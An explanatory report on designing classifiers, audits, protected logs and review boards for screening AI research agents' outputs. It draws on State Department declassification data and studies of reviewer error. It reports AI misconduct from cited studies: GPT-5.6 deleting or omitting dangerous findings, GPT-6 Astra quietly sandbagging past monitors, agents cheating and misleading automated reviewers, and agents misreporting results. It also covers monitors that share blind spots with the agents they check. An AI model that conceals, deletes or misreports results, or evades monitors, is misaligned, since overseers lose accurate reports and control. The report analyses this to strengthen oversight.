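The US State Department has used a system like this on classified records. An executive order declassifies permanent government records after 25 years unless a review finds a reason to keep them secret. The department's reviewers were reading over 100,000 diplomatic cables a year and expected more than 650,000 a year by 2030. In October 2022 the department began a pilot in which a machine-learning model did part of the sorting.

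The model learned from decisions that reviewers had made in 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996. It scored each cable from 0 to 1. Low-scoring cables went into a "release" group, high-scoring ones went into a "withhold" group, and people read the rest. The department then tested the model on more than 78,000 cables from 1997, which people had already reviewed. The model's decisions matched theirs on about 96% of the cables and reduced the reading by up to 63%, according to Government Executive's *State Dept. looks to AI for declassification, FOIA processing*.

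That overall figure combines two very different accuracy rates. Jeffery Charlston, who headed the review division, reported in an article for the American Historical Association (2023) that the model was right on 99.29% of the cables it would have released but only 81.43% of those it would have withheld. The department had designed the model to err towards withholding, since a person would check every decision to withhold.

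In 2023 the department used the model on all 121,536 cables from 1998. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes two rounds of sorting and checking. In the first round, the model was confident about 61% of the cables, and reviewers checked a selection of those decisions. The team then retrained the model on the results and ran it again, and reviewers checked a second time. The expected agreement rates in the first round match the results of the 1997 test.

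| | First round | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Model would release | 60% | 91% |
| Model would withhold | 1% | 1% |
| Model unsure | 39% | 8% |
| Releases checked by people | 1,587 | 2,037 |
| Agreement on releases (expected) | 99.9% (99.3%) | 99.5% (99.0%) |
| Withheld cables checked by people | 1,427 | 405 |
| Agreement on withheld cables (expected) | 86.9% (81.4%) | 58.1% (85.0%) |

Stehle and colleagues describe the first check as a 2.5% random sample. The 3,014 cables are about 2.5% of the year's total, but 1,427 is also the number of cables the model had marked for withholding, so reviewers apparently read all of those and sampled only the cables marked for release. According to their poster, the model made its first predictions before any manual review of 1998 cables, but according to the American Historical Association article, reviewers had already read a sample in March 2023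 and the team had used it to update the model.

The worst result came in the second check, when reviewers agreed with only 58.1% of the decisions to withhold. The reviewers had misinterpreted the declassification guidance, and the problem went away after the team went over the policy with them. Because the model had learned from years of earlier decisions, comparing its labels with the reviewers' exposed their mistake. If a laboratory treated every such disagreement as a classifier error, it would retrain the classifier on some incorrect labels.

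In the end, people decided about 20% of the cables and the department accepted the model's decision on the other 80%. Reviewers read every cable the model marked for withholding or marked as unsure, and a random sample of those marked for release. After retraining, those groups made up only about 11% of the cables. Stehle and colleagues don't break down the other 9% that people decided, some of which people may have read between the two rounds. The 20% is therefore a better guide to the workload than the 8% marked as unsure.

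The department withheld about 2% of the cables, the same as the base rate in the 10,000-output example. Agreement of 99.5% on 2,037 releases means about ten disagreements, which can be used to estimate how many sensitive cables got through. If the same rate holds for the roughly 97,000 cables released on the model's decision, reviewers would have withheld about 490 of them. The department withheld about 2,400, so on this estimate the whole process caught around 83% of the cables that a reviewer would have kept secret. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 73% to 91%.

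Some of the ten disagreements may have been reviewers' mistakes or problems with the data, which would make the true recall higher. But the misread guidance apparently made reviewers too willing to release cables. If the same people checked the sample of releases, they may have approved some cables that they should have withheld, in which case the true recall would be lower.

### Why the cables were a favourable case

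Diplomatic cables have a consistent format and have been digital from the start. The department also had several years of human decisions to train the model on and a fairly stable set of rules. Even so, the team had to adapt the model to topics that were new in 1998 and to the security concerns of 2023. The model could also make mistakes on cables that contained another agency's secrets.

A laboratory starting to sort agents' output would have none of these advantages. Its formats and vocabulary would change from one project to the next, and it would have few labelled examples. If its classifier were as unsure as the State Department's was in the first round, the laboratory would need 33 reviewers to read about 4,000 of the 10,000 outputs. At the department's final rate of 20%, it would need 17. Mistakes would also have different consequences, because a wrongly released cable is at least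 25 years old, while a training trick is most valuable when it is new.

The department spent about $400,000 to develop and train the tool, according to Federal News Network, and the model sorted a year's cables in only 20 minutes. When someone at a public meeting asked about the risk of releasing secrets by mistake, Eric Stein, the official in charge, answered, "Should we just not release anything then and keep the status quo?"

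The method has spread slowly since then. By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, and the department was trying a version on another kind of file, according to its *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The State Department's *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025) describes the review of the 1999 cables as a successful pilot and notes that the department was still exploring the model's use on other records. In June 2026 the department also reduced the work by changing a rule. Other agencies no longer need to send the department certain information from 2006 or earlier before releasing it (Powers, *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver*, 2026). A laboratory could likewise save reading time by deciding that some kinds of finding are not worth restricting.

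Other US agencies have experimented with AI for public records requests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that as of September 2026 the Justice Department had not issued guidance on this use, although a federal advisory subcommittee had called for it two years earlier.

### How often expert reviewers disagree

The workload formula measures how many outputs people read, but not how well they judge them. The closest evidence on how well people judge comes from biology. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers to assess up to four student projects each. The reviewers read a short packet on each project, answered questions based on US government guidance and rated the risk of misuse from 1 to 5. They also chose which of eight measures to recommend,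 such as more training, closer monitoring or stopping the project.

Risk ratings for two of the projects spanned four of the five points. Two randomly chosen experts agreed on about 60% of the measures, which is close to what chance would produce. On average, an expert recommended 2.4 of the eight measures, or 30%, and two people who each picked 30% at random would agree on about 58%. The experts' risk ratings varied as much as those of 49 students, so experience did not seem to make the ratings more consistent.

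A small group of reviewers can miss a view that is fairly common among experts. Two of the eight experts who assessed a project on using insects to spread viruses to crops wanted to stop the project. If a quarter of all experts share that view, a panel of five has a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of including none of them, and a panel of three has a 42% chance. Keeping restricted review small protects the findings but makes it more likely that the reviewers will miss such a view.

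The study probably overstates how much reviewers would disagree on ordinary cases. Greene and colleagues chose projects that were neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, and the reviewers worked alone and could not question the researchers. Greene and colleagues recommend that panel members each form a judgment privately and share it in full before any discussion, so that the first or most senior speaker does not sway the others. They also suggest asking reviewers to write down exactly what harm they foresee and how it would happen. For AI findings, a reviewer could name the reusable part and say what it would make cheaper or better.

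People can disagree even about simpler questions. In *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), readers of administrative texts judged whether each text concerned research. The second reader agreed with the first on 56% of an initial batch and 65% of a later one, and a third agreed with the first on about 70% of both. The second reader answered "unclear" for 30% of the initial batch and 23% of the later one.

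Some disagreement arises because reviewers see different text, and this is easier to fix. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), two people labelling model outputs had an overall kappa of 0.74. On the 62 items where both saw exactly the same text, they agreed on 61, for a kappa of 0.97. A laboratory should therefore give all reviewers the same complete record before concluding that they disagree about the rule.

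### How a machine's label affects the reader

Reviewers also tend to follow the classifier, which helps when it is right. In *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis had people look for sensitive information in real government documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a reader's accuracy on sensitive and non-sensitive documents. Guessing scores 0.5. Labels from a simulated classifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.7 improved the readers' balanced accuracy by 38% and made them 72% faster. Perfect labels improved their balanced accuracy by 60%.

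Those gains are large partly because the unaided readers did badly. Balanced accuracy can't exceed 1, so a 60% improvement means they started at 0.625 or below.

Wrong labels can seriously harm human review. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) tested 14 trained reviewers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Each read 24 paragraphs about a weapon system, 16 of which contained classified information. A model had labeled half of the paragraphs correctly and a quarter incorrectly, and the rest had no label.

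Correct labels helped the reviewers tell classified from unclassified text. But when a machine-learning model wrongly labelled a classified paragraph as unclassified and showed a score, a list of terms and highlighted text as evidence, reviewers detected 25% fewer classified paragraphs than they did without a label. A rule-based model that gave the same wrong label without any evidence caused no significant drop. The evidence may have made the wrong label more convincing, but the two models also differed in other ways.

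In a second experiment, seven reviewers read full documents of up to 113 pages. Correct labels doubled their accuracy on classified documents, but the effect of wrong labels was too uncertain to interpret. Reviewers who accepted a wrong "unclassified" label were more confident than those who correctly rejected one. These experiments were small, but a reviewer who made the same error in a flagging system would let a relevant finding through.

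Stites and colleagues also point out that people are likely to overlook things they rarely encounter. An auditor in the 10,000-output example would find one relevant output in about 470 and could easily stop expecting any. Mixing the 300 audit outputs with the 670 flagged ones would help, because about 19% of the combined pile is relevant. It would also hide the classifier's decision from reviewers, as in the Illinois court's procedure. They would record their own judgment before looking at the score and explanation. Review would lose some of the speed that labels provide, and the cleared reviewers would have to read the audit outputs themselves.

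### Blind double reading

A laboratory can measure disagreement through blind double reading, in which two people read the same item without knowing each other's answer or the classifier's. If they disagree, a third person decides, ideally also without knowing the earlier answers. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, the third reader settled 15 items on which the two annotators and the classifier were not unanimous, and rejected the classifier's answer on 6 of them. The third reader did not see items on which the annotators and classifier all agreed, so a mistake they had in common would have gone unnoticed.

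In the example, having a second person read every item would add 970 reads. If the two readers disagreed on a fifth of the items, a third person would read those 194 as well. The total of 2,134 reads would take about 18 reviewers instead of eight. Rereading only the items that the first reader would let through saves little work, because most items are harmless.

A less time-consuming design is to have two people read a random sample of the outputs. *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (2023) describes a project in which a model had labelled 90,000 images of occupation codes. The researchers sent 10% of the images to pairs of reviewers. They also sent about 14% of each reviewer's images to the same reviewer a second time, to check whether the answers matched. Double reading 10% of the example's 970 outputs would take about 32 extra hours a week. It would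 show how often reviewers disagree, but would catch mistakes only in that 10%.

Two readers can also agree because both have misunderstood the rule. If the State Department had assigned two reviewers to each cable and both had misread the guidance in the same way, their answers would have matched. Reviewers therefore also need test items whose answers the laboratory settled beforehand.

### When agents write more than people can read

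The example assumes a few dozen agents. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, considers a laboratory with 10,000 agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about 10¹² tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would read about 10⁸ words a day, so the agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as those people could read. If the number of agents grew with the world's computing capacity, which has doubled every seven months, the ratio would reach a million after four years.

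Lermen concludes that people would have to rely on short summaries written by other AI systems. They would then need an overseer they could trust, and building one is an unsolved problem in alignment research. He also expects people to check less carefully once the first few results turn out fine.

People don't have to read everything to know how often a system makes mistakes. If reviewers check a sample of 1,400 unflagged outputs and find nothing relevant, they can estimate that the miss rate is below about 0.2%, whether there are 10,000 or 10 million unflagged outputs. The State Department accepted about 97,000 of the model's decisions after people had checked a few thousand. Sampling can also test summaries, if reviewers read the original records for a random selection of summaries and note what was left out.

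Counting tokens also exaggerates the problem, because a reviewer can judge a result without reading every step of an agent's reasoning. At Arcadia's pace, 10,000 agents would produce about 4.2 million outputs a week. A thousand reviewers spending 20 minutes on each output could read 120,000 a week, or about 3%. The agents would produce 35 times as much as the reviewers could read, rather than 10,000 times, but that is still far too much to read in full.

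Sampling reduces the reading needed for the audit, but not for the flagged outputs. With the example's base rate and error rates, the classifier would flag about 281,000 of the 4.2 million outputs. Reading those would take more than 2,300 reviewers, compared with 12 for the audit of 1,400 outputs. Many of the flagged outputs would probably repeat one another, since agents often converge on the same methods, so software could group similar ones and show reviewers one from each group. That would save a lot of reading, but reviewers could miss a new finding if the software grouped it with familiar ones that looked similar.

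The flagged queue grows even with a smaller increase in scale. If agents' output rose 3.3 times in a year, in line with computing capacity, the laboratory in the example would need 21 reviewers instead of eight. To keep the team at about the same size, it would have to cut the share of outputs it flags by the same factor every year. It could do this safely only if the classifier improved or relevant findings became rarer.

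At a constant miss rate, the number of misses also grows with output. At 4.2 million outputs a week, a classifier with 90% recall would miss about 8,400 relevant ones. An audit could estimate that number well, but any particular output would have only about a 1 in 2,800 chance of being in the sample.

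## Findings that never reach the classifier

An audit sample can show how many relevant findings a classifier missed among the outputs it scored, but not how many were absent from those outputs. The research agent may have overlooked a finding, left it out of its report or deleted it.

| What the agent did | What remains in its files | What could still reveal the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked it | Raw measurements, if the experiment took any that show it | Scoring measurements as well as reports |
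| Left it out of the report | Code, logs and results | Scoring those files |
| Deleted it | Possibly nothing | A copy the agent can't alter |

### Findings the agent overlooks

In Anthropic's study of automated alignment researchers, the evaluator gave agents detailed scores on the safety benchmarks but only a pass or fail on general capability. A method that made the model much better at mathematics would have passed just like one that changed nothing, so the agent would have had no reason to mention the improvement.

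This gap is easy to close. The evaluator has to measure the capability scores to reach its verdict, so a laboratory can pass them to the classifier even if it doesn't show them to the agent. Gains on untested abilities are harder to find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they checked only general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. An improvement in programming would have existed only in the trained weights, where a classifier that reads text can't find it. A laboratory could run a wider set of tests on the best few models from each project.

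An overlooked finding does little harm at first, because it can't spread until someone notices it. But it stays in the logs, where a researcher or a newer model may find it later.

### What agents leave out of their reports

Agents' reports often differ from what the agents did. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases inspected. It also cites two case studies from 2026 that point to selective reporting rather than fabrication. Almost all such evidence comes from expert reviewers or a single language-model judge, so the exact rates are uncertain.

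*RIDAR* (2026) catalogues 3,964 integrity problems in the work of research agents, of which 1,541 (39%) involve manipulated reporting. In one case, an agent combined several image-recognition models to classify pictures of plants. To check that its choice of models was stable, it repeated the selection on 40 resamples of the data. One model was selected 38 times, another 25 and a third 22. The agent then added a fourth model without repeating the check. In its final report, it wrote that the chosen models appeared in more than 90% of the resamples, which was true of only one. The correct counts were still in the recorded results.

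Some agents report more carefully. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents began with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Subagents, which do parts of the work for a coordinating agent, hallucinated or misrepresented results five times. The coordinating agent had been told to double-check their work and caught the problem each time.

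None of these studies measured how often agents leave out useful by-products, since they mostly concern weak results presented as strong ones. A coordinating agent that condenses several subagents' work into one paper is especially likely to drop a training trick unrelated to the research question, so a laboratory has to collect the subagents' records too.

An automated flagging system also has to collect the notes that agents write for themselves. In Anthropic's study, every attempt began as a fresh session, and a memory file listed the methods the agent had already tried and their scores. An agent could use such a file to carry a training trick from one session to the next without describing it in a report.

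### The GPT-5.6 experiment

The most direct evidence that an agent may deliberately withhold a finding comes from Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*. They gave four models the role of an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery no human could make in a lifetime. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The agent had to report its progress to an organisation and could send no other message. They also told it that these reports often leak to the military.

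Each prompt contained one main finding and two or three additional ones, all from mathematics, biology or physics. Within each field, the team kept the additional findings fixed and tried eight different main findings, five of them dual-use and three for comparison. The prompts described only what the agent had found, without calling it dangerous or mentioning weapons or misuse. In one mathematics prompt, for example, the agent had proved that it could factor large numbers quickly and had checked the method on 4,096-bit inputs. The model had to infer that fast factoring would break much of today's encryption.

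GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of episodes, it deleted the result and didn't report it. In one factoring episode, it deleted the only copy of the proof, then read the routine files and reported only the ordinary findings. But in another report on factoring, it explained the threat to encryption and recommended treating the result as a top priority. The other three models rarely deleted the finding, and whenever they did, they said so in the report.

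If both percentages refer to the same episodes, GPT-5.6 left the finding out of the report but kept it in the files in 36% of episodes. A classifier could have caught the finding in 7% of episodes by reading only the reports, and in 43% by also reading the remaining files. Only a copy outside the agent's control would have preserved the finding in the other 57%.

These rates may not apply to a laboratory's own agents. The scenario was staged, and a model may behave differently if the scenario looks like a test. The warning about leaks gave the model a reason to stay silent that most research agents would not have. The headline figures also cover only the dangerous findings, so they don't show how often GPT-5.6 leaves out a harmless one.

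Another limitation is that none of the findings concerned AI training. A method that cuts training time by a third looks like good engineering, so its danger is less obvious than that of a proof that breaks encryption. An agent might report such a method without hesitation, or leave it out only because it seemed off-topic. The experiment shows that a current model can recognise a hazard without being prompted to and act on it without telling anyone. It is unknown whether models treat capability-relevant findings the same way.

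### Caution or concealment

GPT-5.6 may have been being careful. It had only one channel, which the prompt described as leaky. A person in the same position might also leave a weapon-relevant result out of a report. An outsider could learn where to look even from a note that something was missing, which is why Conjecture's infohazard policy protects the fact that the company is interested in a technique.

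Kezin and colleagues compare the situation to that of Leo Szilard, the physicist who worked out the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and filed a secret patent on it the next year. Szilard kept his idea out of circulation but left a record of it. GPT-5.6 often left no record when it deleted a result, which was wrong because the organisation it worked for could then neither use the result nor prepare for someone else finding it.

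The other interpretation is that the model hid the result from the people entitled to decide what to do with it. The deletions are the better evidence for this. The prompt described the reports as leaking, not the files, so the model could have avoided that leak by leaving the finding out of the report. Files can leak too, and the model had no safer place to put the proof. But the other models had no safer place either, and they disclosed the findings they deleted.

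A further experiment could help distinguish the two explanations by giving the agent a second, secure channel to a named reviewer. If GPT-5.6 used it, caution would explain most of the silence. If it still deleted the result and told nobody, concealment would be the more likely explanation.

For a flagging system, the motive matters less than the result, because in either case the agent has made a decision that the laboratory meant to leave to restricted review. Deletion may prevent a leak, but nobody can check whether the agent was right about the danger, and the laboratory loses any safety value the finding had. Omission can be worse for secrecy, because the finding stays in files that the research team may open without being warned.

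Good behaviour in a staged test also doesn't guarantee openness elsewhere. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on AI safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. An agent that holds back this way may never produce the finding.

### Rule-breaking in Anthropic's study

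Agents have also concealed things in ordinary research without being given a reason to. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 (2.4%) of the 1,601 methods their agents produced and excluded those methods. A monitoring model scanned the record of each attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 then read every suspicious record in full.

In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it built training data to imitate the benchmark. In eight, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a step the rules prohibited. Some cases fell into more than one group. About 0.5% of all methods involved an attempt to mislead the reviewer, and none of those methods reached the top three on its leaderboard.

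The 0.5% figure covers agents hiding rule violations, so it doesn't estimate how often agents would hide a capability-relevant result. But these cases show that an agent sometimes writes a description with the reviewer's reaction in mind, and a classifier that relied on such descriptions would be easy to mislead.

The true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4%, because the count includes only what the monitors caught. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The agents sometimes wrote down what they were doing and why, which made the cheating easier to confirm. An agent would be harder to catch if it kept its reasons to itself or if the monitor made the same mistakes it did.

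### When the agent and the classifier share a blind spot

Claude Opus 4.8 was both the research agent and the classifier in that study. Using one model for both jobs is convenient, but if the model doesn't recognise a kind of finding as valuable, the agent won't mention it and the classifier won't flag it.

Suppose that 200 relevant findings occur in a week, and that the agents notice 140 of them and overlook 60. The classifier misses 20 in total. These invented figures show two ways the misses could fall:

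| | Unrelated errors | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among the 140 findings the agents noticed | 14 | 2 |
| Misses among the 60 findings the agents overlooked | 6 | 18 |
| Total misses | 20 | 20 |

Recall is 90% in both columns. But with shared blind spots, recall would be about 99% (138 of 140) on a test built from findings that agents had pointed out, and only 70% (42 of 60) on findings they had overlooked. A laboratory therefore needs test items that its agents overlooked, which it can get from audit samples or from people who reread old logs.

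*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from the UK AI Security Institute, explains why such overlap is likely. Agents that share weights, training data and training methods tend to make related mistakes. If ten papers by the same agent all rest on the same wrong assumption, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would. Agents can also make mistakes that people don't expect, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it.

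The argument also covers training agents on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. The same could happen with a flagging classifier. If a laboratory rewarded agents for results that reached the team quickly, and flagged results arrived late, the agents could learn to write reports that the classifier lets through, even without intending to deceive. A laboratory can reduce this risk by keeping the classifier's decisions out of the agents' training.

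Bowkis and his co-authors make a theoretical argument about whether people can trust safety assessments based on automated research. They don't test a classifier or measure how often an agent and its reviewer overlook the same finding. Their argument gives laboratories reason to expect shared blind spots, but no way to predict how many.

More direct evidence comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), which found that models judge their own actions more leniently than they otherwise would. Models rated code for harmfulness and correctness, and the bias was strongest when a model rated its own output. Telling the model that the code was its own made little difference, but the ratings became more lenient when the code appeared as the model's own previous turn in the conversation. A laboratory should therefore start a new session for the classifier instead of asking the agent a follow-up question,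 even though the follow-up costs less.

Using a different model from the agent's as the classifier should also help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or a base architecture, so a model from another company is the better choice in principle. But sending raw logs to a competitor's servers would expose the findings that the system is meant to protect. An open-weight model running on the laboratory's own machines avoids this but is less capable. A different model may also be worse than the agent's own at reading the private vocabulary that agents develop.

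Even a different company's model will share some errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, switching to each vendor's more capable model did not remove the overlap. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify which mistakes the judges share. A laboratory could test several candidate classifiers on findings its agents had overlooked and choose the one that catches the most, even if another model has a higher overall score.

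### Records the agent can't alter

Changing the classifier does not help if the evidence is gone, so the software that runs the agents should keep its own record of every command, file version, measurement and message, including messages between subagents. It should save this record where the agents have no permission to change or delete it. If an agent deletes a file, the record will still contain the earlier version, along with an entry for the deletion. The classifier could treat the unexplained deletion of a result as a reason for restricted review.

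A chain of fingerprints can make tampering visible. A hash function H turns any file into a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The fingerprint of each new record rₙ also depends on the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Removing or editing record 40 changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the laboratory regularly copies the latest fingerprint to a separate machine, an agent can't rebuild the chain without being detected. The chain can't restore a lost record, so the laboratory still needs the protected copy.

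In Anthropic's study, the system froze each agent's mini-paper before anyone saw a result, so the agent couldn't later change its account of what it had planned. One monitor checked the code for prohibited data and methods. Another compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or the paper left out an important detail. If the agent edited the code after approval, the method needed approval again, and the evaluator did not score anything unapproved.

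These safeguards tie the description to the code, which helps a classifier tell what the agent did. They are less useful for unexpected results, because a paper written before training can't describe what training revealed. A second record, generated automatically after training, would have to cover the measurements, the number of runs and any change in speed or general ability.

Software can also reject unsupported claims. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks although none had passed verification. Instructions alone did not solve the problem, but building verification into the system did. A flagging system could mark a run as finished only once its logs, code and measurements were in the protected store. This would prevent missing files, but it would not help if a measurement had never been taken.

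A complete record is a secrecy risk because it brings together the tricks the agents have found, including those they would have discarded, so it needs at least as much protection as the restricted queue. It also can't include a finding that the agent never wrote down or tested.

### An approved way to report a sensitive result

In the GPT-5.6 experiment, the agent had no way to tell the organisation about a dangerous result without risking a leak. A laboratory can give its agents a separate channel directly to the cleared reviewers. The agent's instructions should explain who reads the messages, when to use the channel and what to put in the ordinary report instead. They should also prohibit deleting a result for being dangerous.

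The ordinary report could contain a standard reference number, with no description of the finding. Colleagues would then know the report was incomplete and wouldn't mistake the gap for a negative result. Frequent reference numbers from one project would still be a sign that it had found something, so the laboratory could also use them when it withholds results for routine reasons, such as personal data.

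This channel helps only with findings that the agent recognises and is willing to disclose. Some agents may also send far too much, which would lengthen the review queue. A laboratory could test the channel by giving agents planted results, some sensitive and some ordinary, and checking the protected record to see whether the agent reported each one, left it out or tried to delete it.

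## What happens to a flagged finding

A finding can reach restricted review because the classifier flagged it or because the agent reported it through a secure channel. The reviewers then have to decide who may see it, in what form and for how long.

### One finding, from flag to decision

Suppose an agent working on sycophancy finds that a model trained on examples in a particular order reaches the usual score with two thirds of the usual compute, a 1.5-fold gain in compute efficiency. The same order speeds up training on programming tasks, and a literature search finds nothing like it. The answers to all four rubric questions are yes, so software sends the run's full bundle to restricted review.

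The research team gets a reference number and a date by which to expect a decision. The reviewers see everything in the bundle, including raw measurements and repeated runs. One of them should know how developers train models, and another should be able to judge the finding's value as a safety result.

The laboratory also needs a rule for whether other agents on the project may use the trick. In Anthropic's study, agents read one another's results before each new attempt, so a trick like this one could appear in dozens of later outputs within a day. The laboratory can either keep it out of the agents' shared notes, which slows the search, or let the agents use it and send every output that builds on it to the same reviewers.

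*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) suggests a limit of about two weeks for reviewing a paper before publication. That is slow for agents that finish a project in 48 hours. A laboratory could allow two working days for clear cases and two weeks for disputed ones. It also has to decide what happens when time runs out. Automatic release would let findings out unreviewed when the queue is overloaded, while an automatic hold would give reviewers no reason to hurry. Requiring a senior person outside the group to sign each extension would avoid both problems.

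The reviewers have four options:

| Decision | What it means for the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The team gets the full result | Nobody can withdraw it later |
| Release with details removed | The team learns how far sycophancy fell, but nothing about order or speed | The team can't reproduce or check the result |
| Share with named safety teams | Two teams that need the method get it and agree not to pass it on | Every extra reader could leak it |
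| Continue the hold | Only the reviewers have access until a set date | Other teams may waste time on the same problem |

Biologists have used the middle two options. In 2011 a US advisory board asked scientists who had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals to remove key methods from their paper. Leading researchers then paused such work for about a year while officials revised the safety rules, and *Science* eventually published the paper. Another group that had found a new botulinum toxin left the genetic sequence out of its publication but gave the sequence to colleagues developing an antitoxin.

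Removing details works best when the dangerous part is long and separable, like a genetic sequence. The trick in the example fits in one sentence, and even a hint that order matters would reveal most of it.

### Holding or releasing by default

The system described so far releases every output that the classifier doesn't flag. A stricter laboratory could hold every output until a person clears it. The United States did this with nuclear research under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear production secret from the start. Other information became secret only when an official classified it.

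A classifier's mistake does less harm under the strict default, because the score only determines the order in which people read the findings. A relevant finding with a low score would wait at the back of the queue, where the team couldn't see it. Under the looser default, it would go straight to the team.

However, reviewers also make mistakes. In the earlier example, where 200 of 10,000 weekly outputs are relevant, if reviewers recognise 80% of the relevant findings they read, they would miss the other 20%.

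| | Release unless flagged | Hold until cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant outputs the classifier lets through | 20 | 0 |
| Relevant outputs reviewers clear by mistake | 36 | 40 |
| Total reaching the team | 56 | 40 |
| Reviewers needed | 8 | 83 |

Ten times as many reviewers would hold back only 16 more findings a week. Even this estimate may be too optimistic, because relevant findings are much rarer among all outputs than among flagged ones, and people tend to overlook what they rarely see. If reviewers who had to read everything recognised only 70% of the relevant findings, they would clear 60 by mistake, and the strict default would let more relevant findings through than the loose one. With only eight reviewers, the strict default would also add about 9,000 unread outputs to the backlog every week.

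Wasil and colleagues point out that withholding is reversible and releasing isn't, which is a good reason to hold a doubtful finding for a few days. It is a weaker reason to hold every flagged finding, because delay can also do permanent harm, for example if a company launches a model while the fix for one of its faults is waiting for review.

A laboratory could instead choose the default by project. Suppose a tenth of the outputs come from projects that change optimisers, architectures or data selection, and these outputs contain half of the relevant findings. If people read all 1,000 of them and the classifier sorts the rest, the classifier would miss 10 relevant findings a week instead of 20. The laboratory would need about 15 reviewers to read these outputs and the audit sample.

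### The review boards proposed in 2023

Wasil and colleagues studied how biologists, cybersecurity specialists and nuclear agencies share sensitive information, and proposed three measures for AI companies. They were thinking of people who write papers, not AI agents that produce thousands of outputs.

Wasil and colleagues recommended a review board with at least one member from each of the company's technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would first skim a paper to see whether it needed full review. If it did, they would advise the company's leaders whether to publish, change or withhold it. Each company could decide whether the advice was binding. Wasil and colleagues expected only 3 to 10 decisions to reach full review, noting that OpenAI's website listed 18 publications for 2022. The classifier in the example flags 670 outputs a week, so a board like this could handle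 only appeals and the most valuable findings.

The researchers would also complete a questionnaire. They would imagine that releasing the work led to a catastrophe and describe what might have happened. They would also say how much the work would help the least cautious developers, and whether a narrower release would keep most of the benefits. Wasil and colleagues warn that people may treat the form as a formality or use it to justify a decision they have already made. This risk is greater with agents, which can fill in thousands of plausible forms with almost no effort.

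One proposal for findings that a company withholds is a private, encrypted repository. The researchers would write up the finding, add a time stamp and explain in a short "security statement" why they were not publishing it. If another group published something sufficiently similar, the paper and the statement would become public, and the time stamp would show who made the finding first. If nobody else published the finding within a set period, the researchers could choose to publish it themselves. The physicist Robert Hooke used the same idea when he published his law of springs as an anagram, which established his priority without revealing the law.

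Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers would still have to share credit with the group that published first, and that people would disagree about what counts as similar. In a flagging system, the time stamps would also show how long each hold had kept a finding from others. If outside groups published most of the withheld findings within three months, holding similar ones for a year would achieve little. The time stamps would not show whether a competitor had made the same finding and kept it secret.

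Companies have practices that resemble the review board. Anthropic has a formal infohazard review, and even before the proposal, DeepMind had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects and papers. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, citing the Financial Times, reports that DeepMind has since made review stricter for papers that could interest competitors, with embargoes of up to six months. Anthropic also removes sensitive details, such as training methods, from the risk reports it publishes on its models, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on having outsiders review those reports. No company appears to have described a repository that releases a finding once someone else has published it.

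### RAND's five security levels

Keeping a finding secret also requires protection against theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five security levels for algorithmic insights, based partly on a workshop with 20 experts. Each level adds measures to those of the levels below it and is designed to stop a stronger attacker. RAND does not recommend a particular level.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget | Main additions |
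|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Software that detects intruders, test models kept off the public internet |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know sharing, access based on a person's role |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million | Formal sensitivity labels, codenamed compartments, monitored transfers |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access |
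| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, staff confined to one compartment |

Formal classification starts at level 3, where every insight and related document gets a label such as "internal" or "restricted". Some measures in the detailed list act on these existing labels. At level 3, the file system can stop someone from copying a labelled file to an unapproved place. At level 4, the operating system tracks sensitive files and automatically tags anything made from them, which would help a laboratory follow a trick through the agents' later outputs. The list includes no tool that reads a document and decides how sensitive it is, so a flagging classifier could supply the original label.

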